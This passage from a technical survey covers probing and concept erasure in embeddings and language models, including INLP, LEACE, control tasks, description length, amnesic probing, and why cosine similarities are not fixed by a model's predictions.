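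### Why so little changed

A short calculation shows why the neighbours survived. For two neutral words of length 1, the cosine after treatment is

cos(w′, v′) = [w · v − (w · g)(v · g)] / √[(1 − (w · g)²)(1 − (v · g)²)]

Suppose two words have a cosine of 0.50 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.30 with g, which is a strong bias. Subtracting the g direction from both lowers their cosine with each other to 0.41/0.91, or 0.45. If each instead has a cosine of 0.08 with g, the average for occupations, their cosine with each other falls only to 0.497. Subtracting one direction out of 300 leaves most similarities nearly unchanged.

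The neighbour counts and k-means both revealed the remaining bias without learning any weights. The neighbour counts use cosine similarity, and k-means uses distance, which ranks vectors of equal length in the same order. The failure therefore came from comparing each word with a single direction chosen in advance, not from cosine similarity itself. The debiasing had been designed to make that comparison zero. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

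The neighbour count needs labels, though, because it depends on which neighbours were originally male-biased. It is in effect a simple classifier that predicts a word's label from the labels of its nearest neighbours.

### Removing whatever a linear classifier finds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, made the classifier the criterion. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

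1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the classifier's weights, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than guessing.

They ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after all 35, and k-means no longer recovered the two groups. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left accuracy at 80.7%.

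*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing a single direction, the difference of means, protects against linear classifiers about as well as INLP does and disturbs the neighbours of other words less. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore better evidence of how it picks directions than of how many directions gender occupies. This weakens Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

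In an invented example of how one direction can be enough, each word has two numbers. The first is its position on the he–she direction, and the second reflects the other contexts in which it occurs.

| Word | Original vector | Without the he–she direction | Position after removing the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | −1 |
| receptionist | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | 1 |
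| captain | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 1 |
| boss | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | −1 |

Removing the he–she direction sets the projection to zero, but the second number still separates the groups perfectly. Removing the difference of means, (2, 5), instead leaves the words on a single line. Each group has one word at −1 and one at 1, so no cut-off does better than chance.

*LEACE* (2023) turned this into a theorem. No linear classifier can achieve a lower average penalty than a constant answer if and only if all classes have the same centroid. This holds for every convex penalty (one whose curve has no separate dips), including that of logistic regression. The update rule for logistic regression shows why. Start with zero weights and set the constant b so that p equals the share of positive examples. The average change to the weights is then

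η p (1 − p) (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

If the centroids differ, training moves the weights and lowers the penalty. If they are equal, the weights stay at zero, which is already the best a linear classifier can do.

Many edits give the classes equal centroids. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that moves the vectors least, by average squared distance. For a property with two values it comes to

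x′ = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ], where δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The fraction measures how far x lies towards the positive class, using the same kind of tilted weights that Marks and Tegmark use to classify statements. The formula multiplies the difference of means by this fraction and subtracts the result from x.

LEACE computes this directly, so it needs no rounds of training, and it removes far less than INLP. To erase parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and classifiers could still predict parts of speech better than chance. Small edits also matter when researchers erase information to test whether a model relies on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this method.

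### What the linear guarantee leaves out

Suppose one class has vectors at −1 and 1 on a line, and the other at −3 and 3. Both centroids are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a classifier that squares the numbers separates the classes perfectly. Even a cut-off at 2 gets three of the four right, since the theorem limits the penalty and not the share of correct answers. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal centroids do not force every linear score to an AUC of 0.5 either.

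The same problem occurs with real vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a neural network with one hidden layer could still predict the gender label with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used scored no better than chance on the same vectors, so someone who tried only that classifier would have concluded that the information was gone.

The neighbours also still showed the bias after INLP. For professions, the correlation between a word's former bias and its neighbours' former bias fell from 0.852 to 0.734. The result for danger was the reverse, as a linear classifier found what the centroid method missed. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that "chemist" may still count as male-biased because it is close to other science words that once leaned male, which is a legitimate similarity. Removing that similarity would make the vectors worse at representing chemistry.

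Another gap is that the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. He and colleagues proved that, when the property to erase is associated with the one to keep, a linear eraser cannot avoid this without giving something up. Suppose a linear score averages m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons, with no difference between men and women in either profession. If 90% of the women and 20% of the men in the data are nurses, the averages for women and men differ by

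(0.9 − 0.2)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if the score does not distinguish nurses from surgeons. Hiding gender across the whole dataset therefore means either losing the linear information about profession or leaving gender readable within professions. He et al. tested models that process images, not text. After LEACE, linear classifiers could still read the erased attributes within groups in all four models tested on photographs of faces.

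An experiment on short biographies in *LEACE* may reflect the same problem. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered a classifier's accuracy at naming a person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it named the profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised the gap again to 0.158.

### Erasure in large language models

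Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested erasure on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using vectors from the middle layer. Besides gender in biographies, they erased information about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and about whether a response is safe. After each treatment, they trained a new neural network to recover the property. The table gives the networks' average accuracy in per cent.

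| Property | Always the commonest label | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

CovMatch removes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread, as the classes at ±1 and ±3 do. These directions account for nearly all the remaining information about sycophancy but only about a quarter of what remains about gender. MANCE++ then trains a neural network to predict the property, shifts each vector to weaken the prediction, and repeats this many times. It shifts vectors only along directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary. Accuracy at predicting profession fell by 1.4 points on average.

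The same experiment shows that a network can score at chance even when information about gender remains. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the network scored 53.9% on gender after LEACE, exactly the score from always giving the most common label, but 60.6% after CovMatch. CovMatch only removes directions, so it can't have added information about gender, and the first network must have missed information that remained after LEACE. For MANCE++, Avitan and colleagues also report the result from the step at which the network's accuracy was closest to chance, which makes the erasure look somewhat more complete than it may be. They describe their results as measurements with one kind of probe, not as a guarantee.

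Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, aim for a guarantee that covers nonlinear classifiers. They train one network to compress each vector into a code and another to rebuild the vector from the code and the gender label. The code can drop gender and keep the rest because the second network receives gender separately. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between code and label. On biographies, this reduced classifiers' accuracy on gender to about 56% with BERT's vectors, while accuracy on profession was 74%. With Llama 3.2, accuracy was about 63% on gender and 81% on profession, so some gender information evidently remained.

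The guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and a code that is fully independent of gender, and training ensures neither. It also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, but in biographies gender and profession are correlated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which removed gender from GloVe vectors by another method, also found a trade-off. Probe accuracy fell to near random, but gender became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions.

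*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no feasible edit can both stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a property and leave the other information intact. In the worst case, a vector could hold the property in an encrypted form that neither a probe nor an eraser would find.

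## Random labels as a test of what the classifier itself learns

The erasure experiments used trained classifiers to test whether gender information was still present. But a classifier also learns from its labels, so a high score may reflect that learning more than the information in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training the same classifier on random labels, which correspond to nothing the model could have learned about language, and checking how well it did.

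### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word of a sentence as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on, using 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to all occurrences of that word. If "ran" draws the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective in every sentence. A classifier can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, and it has to guess on words it did not see in training. The measure is

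selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The vectors came from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the classifiers were trained on about 40,000 sentences. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Classifier | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
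| Linear, through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four classifiers are about equally good at real tags, because real tags follow patterns that many words share. If the vectors of past-tense verbs have something in common, one set of weights can handle them all. Random tags have no such pattern, so the classifier needs enough weights to treat thousands of words as separate cases. An ELMo vector has 1,024 numbers, so a linear classifier for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while the network with 1,000 hidden units has over a million. Reducing each vector to ten numbers before classification lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 0.2 points on real tags and 7 points on random ones.

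Low selectivity shows only that the larger network could have memorised the real tags, so Hewitt and Liang examined its errors for evidence that it had. The network was better than the linear classifier at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often labelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspect that the network combined separate signs of plurals and of names into a distinction that ELMo itself may not make.

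Selectivity also depends on the vectors. A linear classifier scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better. But on random tags it scored 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher on real tags because it makes individual words easier to recognise. A network with random weights, placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, reached 96.3% on real tags and 75.7% on random ones. It probably comes close to the second layer on real tags because the classifier can rely more on recognising words.

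*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore partly measures how well the vectors identify words, which weakens the claim that only the classifier can learn a control task. Selectivity can be negative when a property is well encoded but harder to read than the word itself. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity for dependency length (the distance between a word and the word it depends on grammatically) rose steadily as two Pythia models trained but stayed below zero throughout.

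### What recent studies randomise

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word one random tag, as in the original design. Several other recent studies shuffle the labels across individual examples, which is a much weaker test. No rule connects a new example with its random label, so a classifier of any size should score at chance on held-out examples. This check can expose leaks between training and test data, but not a classifier's ability to memorise words that appear in both.

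*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used a probe to distinguish three states of the evidence given to a language model, with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.332, almost exactly the one-in-three chance level. That rules out an error in the test procedure, but the probe could still be relying on another feature that correlates with the three states.

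In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), a probe on a small Qwen3 model separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an accuracy of 0.9975, compared with 0.4875 for random labels. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the prompts scored 0.96, so most of the distinction could be drawn from the wording of the prompts alone. A comparison with random labels cannot reveal such a shortcut, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to the shortcut as well as to the real property. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors encode the property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), removing features such as the data source, the number of answer options and the length of the response reduced a probe's accuracy from 100% to chance.

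A better control randomises the labels but keeps the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. To test for this, one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. A probe that uses only position scores as well on these labels as on the real ones, so any difference between the two scores must come from something else. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with a classifier given only the text, which would catch a shortcut like Nabi's.

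### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be bad at memorising. They argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector. If a probe gives label t the probability q(t | r), its average penalty cannot be lower than H(T | R), which gives

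I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average of [−log₂ q(t | r)]

A better probe brings this bound closer to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however large. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the vectors encoding it.

The same argument leads to an awkward result. A model computes R from the sentence S, so anyone who has the sentence can compute R as well. The vector therefore cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does:

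I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

If every sentence produces a different vector, which is almost certain with real-valued numbers, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vector. The vector then contains as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for BERT's vectors as for the raw text, and we would learn something about language from that result but nothing about BERT.

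In practice, probes do not extract all the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText. In six of the languages, BERT did no better than fastText. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information as a static vector for it. The probes evidently failed to learn to extract all of it from the available training data, so their scores partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

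One reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that ease of extraction is what researchers care about. An encrypted sentence contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. The later layers of a language model can also do only limited computation, so it matters whether earlier layers encode information in a form the later ones can use. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a goal, but object that nobody had defined it rigorously and that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of it.

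Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors x, but only the sender has the labels y. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same classifier on these labels and use it to encode the next block, in which a label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is the description length:

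L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(y in block i + 1 | x in block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. In an invented example, eight different words are each labeled dangerous or harmless. Encoding the first two labels takes 1 bit each. If the classifier then gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, each takes 0.15 bits and the total is 2.9 bits. With random labels, the classifier can do no better than a probability of 0.5 on new words, so the total is 8 bits. A property that takes few examples to learn has a short description, even if a large classifier would eventually reach the same accuracy on random labels.

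Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a network of two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which has the same vector for a word in every sentence, the network got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. Random tags are easier there because a word's random tag never changes with context, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. But the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 kilobits for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, it was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 kilobits for the random ones. Sending the tags without a classifier would take about 5,100 kilobits.

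Description length was also more stable than accuracy across ten classifier designs. On the input layer, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real tags in eight of the ten, but description length was always shorter for the real tags. The number of bits still depends on the classifier and how it learns, so description length does not measure the vectors alone.

### What this means for the cosine

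The cosine is also a calculation on the vector, so it can lose information about a label but not add any. By Pimentel and colleagues' argument, a low cosine score gives only a loose lower bound on how much of that information the vectors contain. A high score is better evidence of a simple pattern than the same score from a large network, because the cosine has so little that can be adjusted to fit the labels. A threshold on the cosine with one fixed vector can divide the 281 words of the danger list in at most 282 ways, out of 2²⁸¹ possible labellings. Choosing the best of ten neighbour counts, as Sommerauer and Fokkens did, adds only log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of freedom.

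The centroid adds more freedom to fit the labels, because it is computed from labelled words. Methods that copy the label of the nearest training word can memorise every training label. A static word vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so such a method assigns the correct random tag to every training word without fitting any weights. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a simple lookup table is the best possible solution to a control task and has no learned parameters. A similarity method can therefore have very low selectivity when training and test examples share words. Leaving out each word in turn, as Sommerauer and Fokkens did, prevents this.

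Description length would put cosine similarity and trained classifiers on the same scale. The cosine would only need to be converted into a probability, for example by a logistic regression with the cosine as its single input, similar to the follow-up Sommerauer and Fokkens planned. The centroid would be computed from the labels already sent, so the description length would also include the bits needed to learn it.

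### Removing information to see whether a model uses it

A property can have a short description even if the model doesn't use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the vectors with INLP and measuring how well the model then predicted words. Any such edit could harm performance, so they removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether performance recovered.

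The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the six properties. Word prediction accuracy starts so high because BERT's input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe | Commonest label | Words: before | Words: property removed | Words: random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
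| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can read where phrases start, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy when the word was visible. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy, although six is too few to establish much.

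The result depends on how much other information the edit removes along with the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the tests. To remove a more detailed set of 45 part-of-speech tags, INLP used 765 projections on vectors of 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but an equal number of random projections lowered it to 4.9%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT uses the tags. LEACE removed 45 directions and lowered accuracy to 71.0%, while removing 45 random ones left it at 94.0%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

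Removing too little is just as misleading. Many studies remove only the direction a probe found, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with a two-number example why that can fail. Suppose a vector contains the label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing that number leaves (0, y). If the model reads the first number, its performance collapses, and if it reads the second, its performance doesn't change. Either way, a new probe can still read the label. Jiang found the same in small models trained to track brackets. Removing one direction lowered a model's accuracy by nearly a third, while a refitted probe still scored 1.000. Using INLP instead lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 3%.

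Even when a model uses a property, it may not use the features the probe relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a true-or-false probe for Google's Gemma 2 into features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits vectors into many separately active parts. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the outputs. Switching off an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%.

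A high cosine is no better as evidence that a model uses a vector. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models produce extra vectors, which training pushes towards the vectors of the relevant part of the image. Across five versions, the cosine with this target correlated at −0.94 with accuracy on a visual search test. Most of that correlation comes from two versions with cosines near 0.77 and an accuracy of 57.1%, while the other three had cosines of 0.46 to 0.56 and accuracies around 70%. Stronger evidence comes from setting the extra vectors to zero, which changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any version, so the models hardly used them.

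### A causal answer that the model does not give

A probe sometimes reads the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the correct value in 73.9% of the cases where the model's output was wrong. Ding and Zhang (2026) report a similar gap between probe and output on questions about cause and effect in *Causal Tongue-Tie*.

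Ding and Zhang used 80 items from the CLadder benchmark whose stories contradict common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They paired each question with its reverse, which asks whether the effect causes the cause. They trained a logistic regression probe on the vector at the last position of the prompt, using items that agree with common sense, and tested it on items that do not. In nine chat models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.969 to 1.000, while the models' own yes-or-no answers had an accuracy of 0.350 to 0.525. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that follows from the story but rely on common sense when they reply.

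Several controls support the probe's score. The main text and an appendix give conflicting accounts of whether the test items influenced the choice of the best layer, but the probe scored at least 0.919 at two layers fixed in advance. Passing the intermediate vectors directly to the model's output layer gave only 0.500 to 0.583, so the answer was not yet in a form the output layer could use.

In their random-label control, Ding and Zhang gave each pair of cause and effect one random label, shared by the question and its reverse. The probe scored 0.64 to 0.69 on average, which gives a selectivity of 0.30 to 0.36. Of the 31 pairs, 13 occurred in both training and test. A classifier that memorised those and guessed on the rest would score about 0.71 if all pairs were equally common. The probe therefore memorised much of what it could, but memorisation does not explain its score of 0.97 on the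 real labels.

This control cannot detect a probe that responds to the form of the question. Reversing the question changes the real label but not the random one, so such a probe could do well on the real task and badly on the control. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with question format. When they trained a probe on one of five wordings and tested it on the others, it averaged 0.672. They base their claim about the probe mainly on a separate set of stories that distinguish direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was always right on that set, but so were the model's own yes-or-no answers, so there was no gap between the two to explain.

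The claim that the models fall back on common sense is also doubtful. A model that always did so would get nearly all of these items wrong, not half of them. Two of the models answered yes to all 80. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.500 on these items and only 0.537 on those where common sense gives the right answer, so its replies to this form of question seem to have little to do with the correct answer.

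Ding and Zhang also tested whether this model uses what they found. They took the direction along which the vectors of paired prompts differ most and removed it at layer 27. This reduced the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts by 96%, whereas removing a random direction barely changed it. But removing the direction of greatest difference is likely to make the outputs more alike whatever that direction encodes. LEACE, which targets the label itself, reduced the difference by only 22%. Moving the vectors along the direction changed the accuracy of the answers by no more than 0.025.

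For 42 items the model had answered wrongly, they then replaced the whole layer 27 vector with one from a common-sense item it had answered correctly. The model then got 57% of the items right, compared with 31% when the vector came from a random item. But layer 27 is the model's last, so almost no computation follows the replacement, and the model may have just given the other item's answer.

Asking the same Qwen model to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse gives better evidence that it can work out the direction. It was right on 79 or 80 of the 80 items, depending on the run. The correct arrow was apparently always option A, so a preference for A could have helped. But that preference cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed below 0.4 when the options were "yes" and "no", with A again correct.

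## Angles that training leaves undetermined

Training could often have given a model different vectors, with different cosines between them, without changing any of its predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this for systems that recommend films and other items in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*

### Rescaling that does not change the predictions

Some recommender systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine of the two films is 0. Tripling the first number in every film vector and dividing the first number in every user vector by three does not change any prediction. But the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to (9 − 1)/10,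 or 0.8. Doing the same to the second number instead lowers the cosine to −0.8.

| Version | Films | User | Predictions | Cosine of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First number tripled | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second number tripled | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

With a factor d_j for each position j, the factors cancel in the dot product of a user u and a film v:

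Σ (u_j / d_j)(d_j v_j) = Σ u_j v_j

They do not cancel in the cosine of two films v and w:

cos = Σ d_j² v_j w_j / [√(Σ d_j² v_j²) √(Σ d_j² w_j²)]

Whether training leaves these factors free depends on its penalty on large numbers, called regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting noise. In Steck and colleagues' model, X is a table of which users chose which items. Training looks for matrices A and B that bring XABᵀ close to X. The rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA are the user vectors. They compared two common penalties:

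on the product: |X − XABᵀ|² + λ|ABᵀ|²

on each set separately: |X − XABᵀ|² + λ(|XA|² + |B|²)

Here |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is on the product, A and B matter only through ABᵀ, so scaling a dimension up in A and down by the same factor in B doesn't change the training objective. If A and B are penalized separately, enlarging either set of vectors increases its penalty. The total penalty is lowest when the squares in each dimension add up to the same amount in both sets, which fixes the scaling. Training then leaves only rotations undetermined, and they don't change cosines.

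The problem matters because there is a reason to use the penalty on the product. Steck and colleagues cite earlier work in which it gave better predictions on held-out data. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one scaling that this penalty permits gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another makes the cosines between users the same as in the raw table, as if the model had learned nothing about them.

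They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained models with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of cosines between items. They compared these patterns by eye, from pictures, and did not score how well each one recovers the clusters. They also leave open whether the unique cosines produced by separate penalties are the best measure of similarity. Cosines that training fully determines can still match people's idea of similarity poorly.

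### Why a linear classifier is unaffected

A linear classifier can undo the rescaling by changing its weights:

w · x + b = Σ (w_j / d_j)(d_j x_j) + b

Every classifier on the original vectors therefore has a counterpart on the rescaled vectors, and vice versa. The two give each example the same score, so they fit the labels equally well. If a single classifier fits best before the rescaling, its counterpart fits best afterwards and makes the same predictions, including on new examples. For example, a classifier can tell the two films apart with the weights (0, 1) on the original vectors and (0, 1/3) after the second number has tripled.

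The same argument works for any invertible matrix M, which can mix dimensions as well as stretch them, because w · x = (M⁻ᵀw) · (Mx). The constant b also absorbs any shift of all the vectors by the same amount. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe these rules and point out that a penalty on the squared weights breaks them. After rescaling, the penalty on the counterpart of w is

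λ Σ (w_j / d_j)²

A classifier trained with a penalty on its squared weights relies more on a dimension whose values have been tripled, because a weight one third as large then makes the same contribution and incurs a ninth of the penalty. Widely used software such as scikit-learn adds this penalty to logistic regression by default. The scaling matters less with more labelled examples, because the fit to the labels then outweighs the penalty.

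With few examples, the scaling matters even without a penalty, because many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. Suppose the only training examples are a positive one at (1, 1) and a negative one at (−1, −1). The boundary with the widest margin has weights proportional to (1, 1), which give a new example at (1, −2) a negative score (1 − 2 = −1). If the first number in every vector triples, the training examples are at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the weights are proportional to (3, 1), and the new example, now at (3, −2), gets a positive score (9 − 2 = 7). The predicted label flips, although the vectors contain the same information. Researchers often train probes in this situation, with thousands of numbers per vector and a few hundred labelled examples.

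Difference of means has the same weakness as the cosine, because rescaling changes its score from θ · x to Σ d_j² θ_j x_j. The variant that Marks and Tegmark used to classify new data of the same kind, θᵀΣ⁻¹x, is unaffected, because the covariance matrix Σ changes along with the vectors and cancels the d_j² factors. In their tests the plain version was about as accurate as logistic regression, so the scaling LLaMA-2 happened to have did it little harm.

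Rescaling a representation's dimensions changes a probe's weights even when its predictions stay the same, so comparing those weights with another direction by cosine can mislead. Suppose a probe's weights and a difference of means are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Tripling the first dimension turns the difference of means into (3, 1), while the weights that give the same predictions become (1/3, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.6. Yao and colleagues note that researchers still treat both as the same kind of direction because a computer stores both as lists of equal length.

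### Fixing the lengths during training

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds to Steck and colleagues by attributing the problem to the training rather than to the cosine. If training must keep every item vector at length 1, the model can't rescale the dimensions, because that would change the lengths. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training doesn't help, because the cosine already does that. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training with the cosine as a remedy, so the two sides differ mainly on how much of the problem comes from the cosine.

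Bouhsine's conclusion holds for realistic models, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that a rescaling could preserve all the lengths only if the vectors had zeros in the rescaled positions, but a gain in one position can also make up for a loss in another. At length 1, the two films from the example are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first numbers by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.8. No such rescaling preserves every length if there are at least as many items as dimensions and their directions vary enough.

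The text around one of Bouhsine's figures also wrongly states that multiplying the first number in both item vectors by d and the second by 1/d keeps their inner product the same. With d = 2, the film vectors become (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their inner product goes from 0 to 3.75. Only the inner products between items and users stay the same, because the user vectors are multiplied by the inverse factors.

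Many models made for comparing texts or images fix the lengths in training, which removes the freedom. CLIP, which matches images with captions, is one example, and Bouhsine also lists sentence-transformers. Bouhsine also writes that the cosines of sentence-transformers reflect genuine semantic relationships, but offers no experiment to support this. Users may be unable to tell whether a model belongs to this group, because the length of the final vectors does not reveal whether training used the cosine. *Semantics at an Angle* (Kisung You, 2025) notes that the embedding services of OpenAI and Google returned vectors of length 1 in April 2025.

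Skip-gram has the same freedom as the recommender. It learns one set of vectors for words and another for their contexts, and its training objective contains only dot products between the two sets. Yet cosines between its word vectors agree fairly well with human judgments of similarity. The training procedure may be one reason. Each update moves a word vector by a multiple of a context vector, and the context vector by the same multiple of the word vector. If the steps are small, the sum of squared values in each dimension therefore grows by nearly the same amount in both sets. When both sets start close to zero, they end up balanced, as they would with separate penalties. The cosines are then reproducible, but they depend on the training procedure as well as on the predictions the model has learned to make.

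### The same freedom in language models

A language model also makes its predictions with two sets of vectors. It computes a vector λ(x) for the text so far, has a fixed output vector γ(y) for each possible next word or piece of a word, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out how both can change without affecting the predictions. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector γ₀, and replace the vectors with

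g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

The new dot product is

ℓ(x) · g(y) = λ(x) · γ(y) − λ(x) · γ₀

The last term is the same for every possible next word, so it cancels when the model turns the scores into probabilities. The predictions therefore do not determine the cosines between output vectors. Because A can mix dimensions, it allows a wider range of changes to the vectors than Steck and colleagues described.

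Park, Choe and Veitch responded to this in 2024 by choosing a particular inner product for language models, which they call the causal inner product. Instead of γ · γ′, it uses

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = (Aγ) · (Aγ′) = γᵀAᵀAγ′

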